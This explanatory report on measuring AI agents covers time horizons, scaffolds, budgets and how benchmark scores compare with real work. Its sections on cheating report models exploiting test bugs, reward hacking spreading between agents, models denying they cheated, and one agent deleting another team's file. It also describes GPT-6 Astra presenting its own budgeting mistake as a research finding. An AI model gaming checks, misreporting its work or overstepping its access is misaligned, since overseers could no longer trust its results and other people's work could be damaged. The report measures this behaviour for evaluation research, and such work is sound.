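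The long-run doubling time has stayed at six to seven months with new tasks, different curves and ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times. A comment on *How to game the METR plot* also notes that many other curves lead to the same exponential trend. Estimates for shorter periods are more sensitive to these choices. Switching from TH1.0 to TH1.1 cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than twice the largest change from adjusting the human times. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

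The latest growth rate is the most sensitive, because it depends on tasks that METR has mostly not timed. Between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are twice as long as they should be, Astra's horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, and the doubling time is 5.2 months. If the estimates are half as long as they should be, the doubling time is 2.6 months. Either error is well within the usual margin of error for METR's estimates of single tasks, but it would distort the horizon this much only if most of the long tasks shared it. Even a doubling time of 5.2 months would be faster than the long-run trend, so growth has probably sped up, but it is uncertain by how much. Timing people on even a few of TH2's longest tasks would show whether the estimates are consistently too long or too short.

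## How scaffolds, budgets and cheating change the scores

The same model can get different coding scores and time horizons under different set-ups. Switching a strong model between good scaffolds usually changes its coding score by a few points, although larger gaps occur. Budgets, repeated attempts and the treatment of cheating can matter more. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

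### What a scaffold does

Many programmers call a scaffold a harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model as part of it.

Suppose an agent has to repair a fault in a web framework. The scaffold's prompt describes the job and may tell the model how to work, such as by reproducing the fault before editing anything. Its tools determine what the model can do. A command line is enough to search files, change them and run tests, but many scaffolds add separate tools for each. The working loop runs each action the model chooses, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action. Context management determines which earlier results the model still sees after a hundred steps. Retry rules cover commands that hang and services that don't respond. Some scaffolds also generate several candidate actions or solutions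 and select one. A stopping rule ends the run when the model submits its work or the budget runs out.

Scaffolds vary widely in size. *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools. Freehand, a scaffold from Microsoft Research and several universities, has about 350 tokens of instructions and one tool, a command line.

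Minor settings unrelated to a model's programming ability can decide whether a run succeeds. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test in which the company Workloft gave two Claude models a program that takes 35 seconds to build. The models passed one of four runs when each command had a fixed limit of 20 seconds, and all four when they could choose the limit themselves. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues lost 13 runs because two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grading software used.

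### The same model in different scaffolds

Early comparisons found that scaffolds had large effects on scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 264 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (52.8%) with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 316 (63.2%) with a version of SWE-agent that had more tools. With Anthropic's own scaffold, it scored 63.7%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on the same benchmark with the scaffold of its developer, xAI, than with SWE-agent. It also reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between that scaffold and Claude Code. A launch table that gives each model a different scaffold could easily put models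 of that generation in the wrong order.

In a larger and better controlled test, Dan and colleagues ran three open models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on all 642 tasks of Pro V2 in each of three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent has a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing, and have no such limit. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

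The scaffold's effect was small, but larger than those percentages suggest. At a pass rate of 80%, for example, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical spread of about 2 points between scaffolds, and 2.7% corresponds to a spread of 6 to 7 points between models. A 2-point difference could reverse the order of two models with close scores. The one exception to the small effects was Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

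For time horizons, the obvious worry is that METR underestimates models by testing them in its own simple scaffolds instead of the products that programmers use. METR (2026) checked this in February with two models:

- Claude Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and in Claude Code, which can start subagents to search code or plan.
- GPT-5 ran in Codex, also a simple loop, and in Triframe. Before each step in Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

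METR then resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The products' more elaborate prompts didn't always help. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply.

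METR infers that the difference is probably small for other recent models too. That is reasonable for its own tasks, which agents do without human help. But the test doesn't cover work in which a person checks in often, which is what Claude Code and Codex are mainly designed for. METR also thinks small changes to the two products, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could make them moderately better.

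Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, a test of terminal-based software tasks, found a wider spread but had far fewer runs. It ran Kimi K3 30 times in each of 12 scaffold configurations, and pass rates ranged from 50.0% in OpenCode and Hermes to 66.7% in Codex. The gap is five tasks, and each score has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the ranking is very weak evidence of which scaffold is better. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) has the same problem on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to four tasks out of 15, but the difference between the best and worst scaffold was not significant for any of the three models.

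### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed workflows, tools and time limits help weak models and hold back strong ones. Its scaffold lets the model choose its own time limits, edit its own context and see how much it has spent. The paper reports that, across three families of frontier models, this scaffold beat the developer's own in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. With weaker models, the developers' scaffolds did better.

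The researchers were testing their own product, although a win in every setting would be unlikely to happen by chance. Alfred and Bob's test supports the result on cost but not on accuracy. Apart from the slow build, their minimal and prescriptive scaffolds both passed every run, and the minimal one was 13 to 17% cheaper. The minimal scaffold also did at least as well with the small model, Haiku 5.5, as with the large one.

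Weaker models can gain a lot from a scaffold built for the task. On a chemistry task in *Harness-Zero* (2026), an automatically tuned scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 33% to 58% and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B from 16% to 48%. But extra scaffolding did not help by itself, as Qwen's score fell to 12% when it reviewed its own steps without guidance developed for the task.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is the best evidence that no simple rule predicts how much a scaffold changes a model's score. Its researchers tested five models in three scaffolds on questions for AI assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The advantage of a multi-agent scaffold over ReAct also did not extend to the Google and OpenAI models.

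A model's score in a given scaffold may depend more on its training than on its strength. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a method called Polar, which trains a model while it works inside an existing scaffold. One model gained 22.6 points from this in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, which its own developer made, presumably because it had already learned to work in Qwen Code.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in the same scaffold, because product scaffolds change between releases and nobody can reproduce a score after an update. This is better for comparing models, but it can underrate a model whose training suits another scaffold. A company choosing a coding product should therefore look for scores measured in the products it is considering.

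### Budgets and repeated attempts

Every test needs a limit, and each kind of limit favors different models. A token limit hurts models that reason at length, a time limit hurts those on slow servers, and a money limit hurts expensive ones. With a limit of $2, a model that costs half as much per token as another can read and write twice as many tokens.

METR checks whether a token limit is too tight by plotting the score the model would get at each lower limit, counting runs unfinished by then as failures. If the curve is still climbing at the actual limit, more tokens would probably help. Opus 4.5's curve in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens per run, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, looser settings and more reasoning effort nearly doubled GPT-5's score.

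Testers can also use a budget to run several attempts at each task. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The final score reaches 87.5% only if a reliable checker picks a successful attempt.

Real attempts are not independent in this way. Near its time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks and never solved another third. If it has an even chance on each attempt at the remaining third, a single attempt still gives 50% overall. But three attempts give only

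1/3 + 1/3 × 0.875 = 62.5%

and even unlimited attempts could not get past 67%.

A weak checker takes away more of the gain. Suppose the checker accepts every correct solution but also 20% of the wrong ones, and the scaffold submits the first solution it accepts. Each attempt then has a 50% chance of producing an accepted correct solution, a 10% chance of an accepted wrong one and a 40% chance of a rejection. With three attempts, the chance of submitting a correct solution is 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16), or 78%.

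| Three attempts, 50% average success per attempt | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect checker | 87.5% |
| Independent attempts, checker accepts 20% of wrong solutions | 78% |
| Independent attempts, random choice | 50% |
| A third always solved, a third never, perfect checker | 62.5% |
| A third always solved, a third never, checker accepts 20% of wrong solutions | 59% |

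Correlated failures and a mediocre checker together reduce the gain from 37.5 points to about 9. If the checker is the benchmark's own hidden test, the score benefits from help that a user wouldn't have.

### What a solved task costs

The cost per solved task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, a solved task costs $4. If attempts are independent and the checker is perfect, stopping after the first success keeps the cost at $4 however many attempts the scaffold allows. With a mixture of tasks like GPT-5's, which includes some the model can never solve, a limit of three attempts raises the cost to about $6.10, because each of those unsolvable tasks uses all three attempts.

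In 2026, scaffolds often differed more in token use than in accuracy. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task on Pro V2 with the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million with all three scaffolds, so a scaffold that saves tokens with one model may not save them with another.

Published costs can be misleading if they leave out failures. Runta gives two medians for each scaffold, one for successful runs only and one for all tasks:

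| Scaffold (all with Kimi K3) | Pass rate | Cost, successes only | Cost, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66.7% | $0.12 | $3.47 |
| Claude Code | 63.3% | $0.29 | $18.34 |
| Pi | 60.0% | $0.07 | $2.43 |
| Exo Harness | 53.3% | $0.07 | $1.05 |
| OpenCode | 50.0% | $0.06 | $3.24 |

OpenCode is the cheapest of the 12 configurations by the first measure and the fourth cheapest by the second. Some failed runs are very expensive because the agent keeps trying, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Claude Code's high cost here may partly reflect the pairing, since Anthropic built it for Claude models. Claude Code reused stored text less than any other scaffold. In its successful runs, a median of 68% of input came from the cache, compared with 88% for Codex. Runta sells the computing service used for the test, but the choice of scaffold doesn't obviously affect its sales.

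### Working past the context window

An agent can work on a task that produces far more text than its context window holds. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and each step adds 5,000. If nothing is removed, the agent runs out of room after 40 steps. If the scaffold replaces the old material with a 10,000-token summary whenever the context reaches 160,000 tokens, the agent gets 30 more steps after each summary. Nine summaries are enough for 300 steps, which produce 1.5 million tokens.

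Each summary discards more than 90% of the text, so the agent may lose something it needs later. If a fact from the first steps has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving all nine is 63%. Notes in files avoid this because a file stays the same until the agent changes it, but the agent still has to write the fact down and remember to check the file.

Subagents also save context space. A lead agent might send ten subagents to read 100,000 tokens of code each and return 500-token answers. Together they read a million tokens, but the lead agent's context grows by only about 5,000. However, the lead agent then has only the subagents' reports to work from.

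The measured gains from scaffold features are modest. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a gain of 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro from adding a subagent that searches code. In METR's comparison, Claude Code's subagents and to-do lists didn't measurably increase Opus 4.5's time horizon, and the lists probably made the model stick to its plan too closely. Kimi K3 scored about as well in web research with summaries as with its full context window, so the summaries evidently lost little that mattered.

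Freehand lets the model decide what to keep in its context instead of summarizing at a fixed point. It also changes the prompt, tools and time limits, so its overall lead doesn't show how much letting the model manage its context contributes.

Window size therefore no longer directly limits task length. It still limits how much the agent can consider at once, which matters when a decision depends on many scattered details that a summary would drop.

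### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In its June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of this than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
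|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The choice of how to count cheating changes the estimated time horizon from 11.3 hours to 270, a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress.

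Counting cheating as failure gives credit only for work done as instructed, which is what most readers want from a score. But it can underestimate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the curve beyond them is mostly extrapolation. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five working years. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming work it did not do.

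METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That makes 11 hours more plausible than 270, but because the judgment relies partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence for the trend. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

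Sol was an extreme case, but cheating is common. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. METR also has the least data on long tasks, so each undetected case of cheating distorts those results more.

### How often models cheat

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results and describes the design, in which each scenario runs five times.

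| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 60%. Gray Swan's definition is also broader than METR's. It includes crossing a boundary to reach a goal, as when an agent freed up storage by deleting a file that another team was using, so these rates can't be used to correct a benchmark score. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is a good reason to ask whether anyone checked its runs on DeepSWE, where it almost matched GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't show that the model cheated there.

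Cheating also depends on instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and reviewed all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Stricter prompts cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

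Cheating can also spread between agents when a scaffold lets them share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Attempts that share a record are therefore far from independent.

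All these rates depend on detecting cheating, and asking the model is not enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case it reported but warned that its software could have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judgments by building loopholes into the tasks that automatically reveal when an agent uses them. This makes detection reliable for the planted loopholes, but not necessarily for others.

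### Settings to publish with a score

A reader can interpret an agent's score, and another tester can try to reproduce it, if the publisher states:

- the exact model version and reasoning effort, and whether another model took over any tasks;
- the scaffold and its version, with the prompt, the tools and any changes made for this model or benchmark;
- the limits on tokens, time, steps and money for each run, the time limit for single commands, and how many runs reached a limit;
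- the number of attempts per task, whether they shared any information, and who or what chose the final answer;
- the size of the context window in use, and whether the scaffold summarized old text, kept notes or used subagents;
- whether the agent had internet access or could see the project's later history;
- the average cost per attempt and per solved task, with failures included. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) also records steps, idle time and types of failure;
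- how the testers looked for cheating, how many runs they reviewed, and the score with cheating counted as failure and as success. NIST (2025) asks evaluators to publish what they find, which would also help others repair the tasks.

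## How the scores compare with performance in real work

A patch succeeds on a coding benchmark if it passes the tests, but a project's maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Agents also do worse than their benchmark scores suggest on research tasks inside AI companies and on paid freelance projects, though they are improving very fast on some of this work.

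### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

The finding about maintainers comes from a study METR published in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own project's past decisions. METR therefore showed them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automated tests.

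The study covered only three projects and used four reviewers, and the models are now at least a year old. The agents also had only one try, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after reviewers comment and submit it again. Many of the rejected patches might have been accepted after revision. The study shows that a pass rate overstates how much finished work a model delivers, but not that the models were incapable of finishing it.

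An earlier METR study, from August 2025, examined how much work such patches still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests on 38% of them. None of the passing patches was ready to merge, typically because they lacked proper tests or documentation or the code was untidy. METR estimated that fixing one would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needs for the whole task, so a patch that fails review can still save time.

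A model's time horizon depends heavily on what counts as success. If reviewers rejected half of the successes on tasks at a model's 50% horizon, only a quarter of its attempts at those tasks would be usable. If they rejected half at every task length, the model would never exceed 50%, even on tasks that take a minute, and so would have no 50% horizon. This is only an illustration, because METR's tasks are not patches for a maintainer to merge.

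### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) has some of the best public data on tasks that people gave to agents because they needed the results. According to its main figures, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in roughly doubled between March and October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose even faster for tasks of four to eight hours.

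METR's curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. Suppose the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 hours in the second, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints. In October, the odds of success were 0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 0.85 in the first group and 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54 in the second. The typical task is twice as long in the second group, so the slope is ln(0.85 ÷ 0.54), or about 0.46, per doubling of task length, and the curve crosses 50% success at 2.2 hours.

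| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished unaided, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Finished unaided, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough. A curve of this kind fits any two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't show whether the curve is right, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used to calculate them. Still, the 50% horizon for October is 18 times shorter than the roughly 40 hours estimated for GPT-6 Astra from METR's tasks, and is close to what METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025.

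The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the software that runs a finished model). A team that mostly needs its training runs monitored would therefore rate the same agent much higher than a team that writes inference code.

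According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original task set. Newsroom America adds that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### Why the internal horizons are so much shorter

Part of the explanation is how OpenAI measures the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September 6 with the same main title, describes the method OpenAI used at the time. An AI classifier read the records of agents' work, estimated how long a person would have taken and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Nobody timed a person on any of the tasks, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If the classifier puts some one-hour tasks in the group for four to eight hours, and some ten-hour tasks in the group for two to four, the success rates of the groups move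 closer together and the fitted curve becomes too flat, which particularly affects the 80% horizon.

The two sets of hours may also describe different people. METR's hours are for newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers work on their own code every day. If the classifier estimates how long one of those researchers would need, a newcomer would need much longer for the same task. METR's outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as its engineers on the engineers' own code, and multiplying 2.2 hours by those factors gives 11 to 40 hours. At the high end, the difference between insiders and newcomers would explain the whole gap. However, the factors come from a handful of problems at one organization, and OpenAI's September report says only that the classifier estimates the time "a human" would take, so the true correction could be much smaller.

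METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, while requests in real work can leave out important background. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run went wrong overnight, without mentioning that a colleague had changed the data the day before or that an explanation is useless unless it suggests a fix. People fill in such background without noticing, but an agent often needs someone to supply it. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention.

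The success rate therefore depends on whether it includes tasks that agents finished with human help. The October figure of 35% counts only tasks they finished unaided. If people still stepped in on half of all successful tasks of that length, the rate including those tasks would be about 70%. The share that needed help has probably fallen since July, so 70% is likely too high, but the rate with occasional help must be well above 35%.

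Researchers also choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices could explain part of the improvement. But someone who starts to trust an agent may also give it harder jobs, which lowers the success rate even as the agent improves. The September report describes a shift toward longer and higher-level tasks, which suggests that researchers were doing this. High-level planning still made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced, so OpenAI's data provide little evidence of how agents would do if researchers asked them to decide what to work on.

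METR's test has none of these complications because it gives every model largely the same tasks. This makes it better for comparing models over time but worse for predicting how a model will perform on the everyday work a researcher gives it.

### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

Naam's case against METR's chart compares chart-based 80% horizons with the same OpenAI data and with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The chart-based horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal ones, and the AI 2027 forecasts are 111 and 114 times as long. For the best models at the start of September, the factors are 133 and 177.

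These ratios imply that the companies' own horizons are 12 minutes for OpenAI (Naam's 26.7 hours for the best models in September, divided by 133) and 9 minutes for Google (the same figure divided by 177). The rough calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks gave 16 minutes, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems about right.

Naam infers the other side of the comparison from a capability index, and it is less reliable. The factor of 33 doesn't depend much on the index, since the rough estimate of seven hours for GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon, divided by 12 minutes, gives a similar factor of 35. But the factor of 133 depends on the index and is probably several times too high.

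The published numbers do differ roughly 30-fold at 80% success, but it is less clear that this gap shows METR's chart is wrong. Naam's article responds to three objections.

The index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. As the calculation for Astra shows, this possibility casts more doubt on the largest ratios than on the main ones.

Another possible reason for the gap is that some of the companies' tasks are impossible. Researchers ask for things that turn out not to work, such as a speedup that the hardware doesn't allow. METR goes to great lengths to remove impossible tasks from its set, but companies can't remove them from their daily work. If, hypothetically, a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the rest to reach 80%. Excluding that fifth from the October figures would raise the success rates to 57.5% and 44%, and the implied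 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. Astra's seven hours would then be about 10 times the implied horizon instead of 26 times.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's comparison hardly covers Anthropic, and he criticizes the company for not publishing comparable data. Anthropic does report that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The share rose steeply, but nobody can convert it into a time horizon or compare it with OpenAI's 46%.

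Naam's second claim is that agents improve much more slowly inside companies than on the chart. The size of that gap depends heavily on the choice of the 80% horizon. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose by only about 30% between March and October, from 13 to 16 minutes. The 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, or one doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's current 3.6 months but faster than the seven months it reported in 2025. Agents got much better at tasks of several hours, and the curve became flatter, so the point where it crosses 80% hardly moved.

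Which of the two matters more depends on what one wants to predict. For a company deciding whether it can stop checking an agent's work, Naam's 80% threshold is already lenient, and the slow growth is discouraging. The rise from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks is more informative for a forecaster who wants to know whether agents are starting to do longer pieces of research. Naam is right that a seven-hour horizon at 80% does not mean an agent will finish a day of a researcher's work four times out of five.

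### Work that people mark

Epoch AI built its test around a decision made in any office, where somebody reads the result and judges whether it is good enough. It took five kinds of work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and scored models by the standard it applies to employees. Each task has a rubric listing what a good result must do, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be willing to automate the task.

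*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the rubric items on average in the October round. The paper still counts these tasks as failed, because a manager would have sent every result back. Nor does the score mean that automation is two thirds complete, since the models may have met the easier items. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments.

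Grading with a rubric can catch errors that an automatic test may miss. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own mistake had caused them. An automatic test might have missed this because the code ran and the report had a conclusion.

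Hong reports that every model again fell short of the employee standard in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they favored their own output over better work by people.

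The test is biased toward failure because Epoch AI drops tasks that models can do. It had already removed a simple chart-making task, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try and which Epoch AI now partly automates. The finding that no model can do any of the tasks is therefore partly a result of how Epoch AI chose them. The rubric scores are more useful for tracking progress than the number of tasks automated, which is zero by design until a model passes one.

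The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, such as design, architecture and video production. People compare the agent's result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, or about six projects. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

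In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 100 projects. Its table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those models were released only a little earlier, and few measures of real work have moved this fast.

Even so, the scores are well below what a time horizon would suggest. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope should complete about 73% of 11.5-hour tasks, but Astra completed about 21% of the projects. The obvious reason is that the horizon comes mostly from software tasks, while much of the index consists of visual work, such as a commercial architect's drawings, which a client has to like and hidden tests can't grade.

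The rapid rise in scores may overstate how quickly the models improved, because a project counts only when the result reaches professional level. A model that improves from useless to nearly acceptable scores no higher, while a slightly better one may pass dozens of projects at once. The models of 2025 were probably more capable than 2.5% suggests, and some of the later rise reflects earlier improvements that fell short of the threshold. The threshold still matters to a client who wants to pay for finished work.

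METR added its own tasks of this kind in November. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts disagree about the first task. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America also quotes METR describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements are compatible if work can clear the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use. METR's description is the better one to rely on because it comes from the people who did the scoring and includes an improvement that calling none of the evaluations useful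 leaves out.

Nobody can yet say how fast models are improving at tasks that are hard to verify, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain difficult to establish. Every result takes an expert's time, experts disagree, and a doubling time can't be calculated from ratings that run from "clearly below" to "borderline above".

### Finishing a task and speeding up a person

All these measures test whether an agent can do a job. Employers often want to know how much faster their staff work with an agent, and the two results can be very different.

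Suppose a task takes a person T hours alone. With an agent, the person spends c hours writing the request and checking the result, and there is a probability p that the result is usable. If it isn't, the person does the task from scratch. The expected human time is then

c + (1 − p) × T

and delegating saves time only if p is greater than c ÷ T. For a three-hour task with 45 minutes of instructions and checking, the break-even point is a success rate of 25%. At OpenAI's March rate of 23%, a researcher would have spent 3.06 hours on average, slightly more than without the agent. At October's 46%, it would be 2.37 hours, a speedup of 1.27 times. Doubling the success rate turns a small loss into a moderate gain. Even an agent that never failed could not make this person more than four times as fast, because of the 45 minutes.

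The formula is too pessimistic when a failed attempt is still useful, as with the patches that needed 20 to 30 minutes of repair, and too optimistic when a bad result looks good and the person doesn't discover the problem until a week later.

METR's first randomized trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also cites. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

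At the time, the best models had horizons of about an hour, and the formula suggests why that was not enough. These developers knew the code and could do their own tasks quickly, so checking an agent's work took a long time by comparison. The result is no longer evidence about what current agents do for programmers, but it is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

In February 2026, METR published an update estimating that tasks now took developers from the first trial 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered both figures unreliable and thought the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others didn't submit tasks they would have hated to do by hand, so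 the tasks on which AI helps most were missing from the trial. METR decided to change the trial's design.

In November, METR piloted a different study design, in which no participant has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

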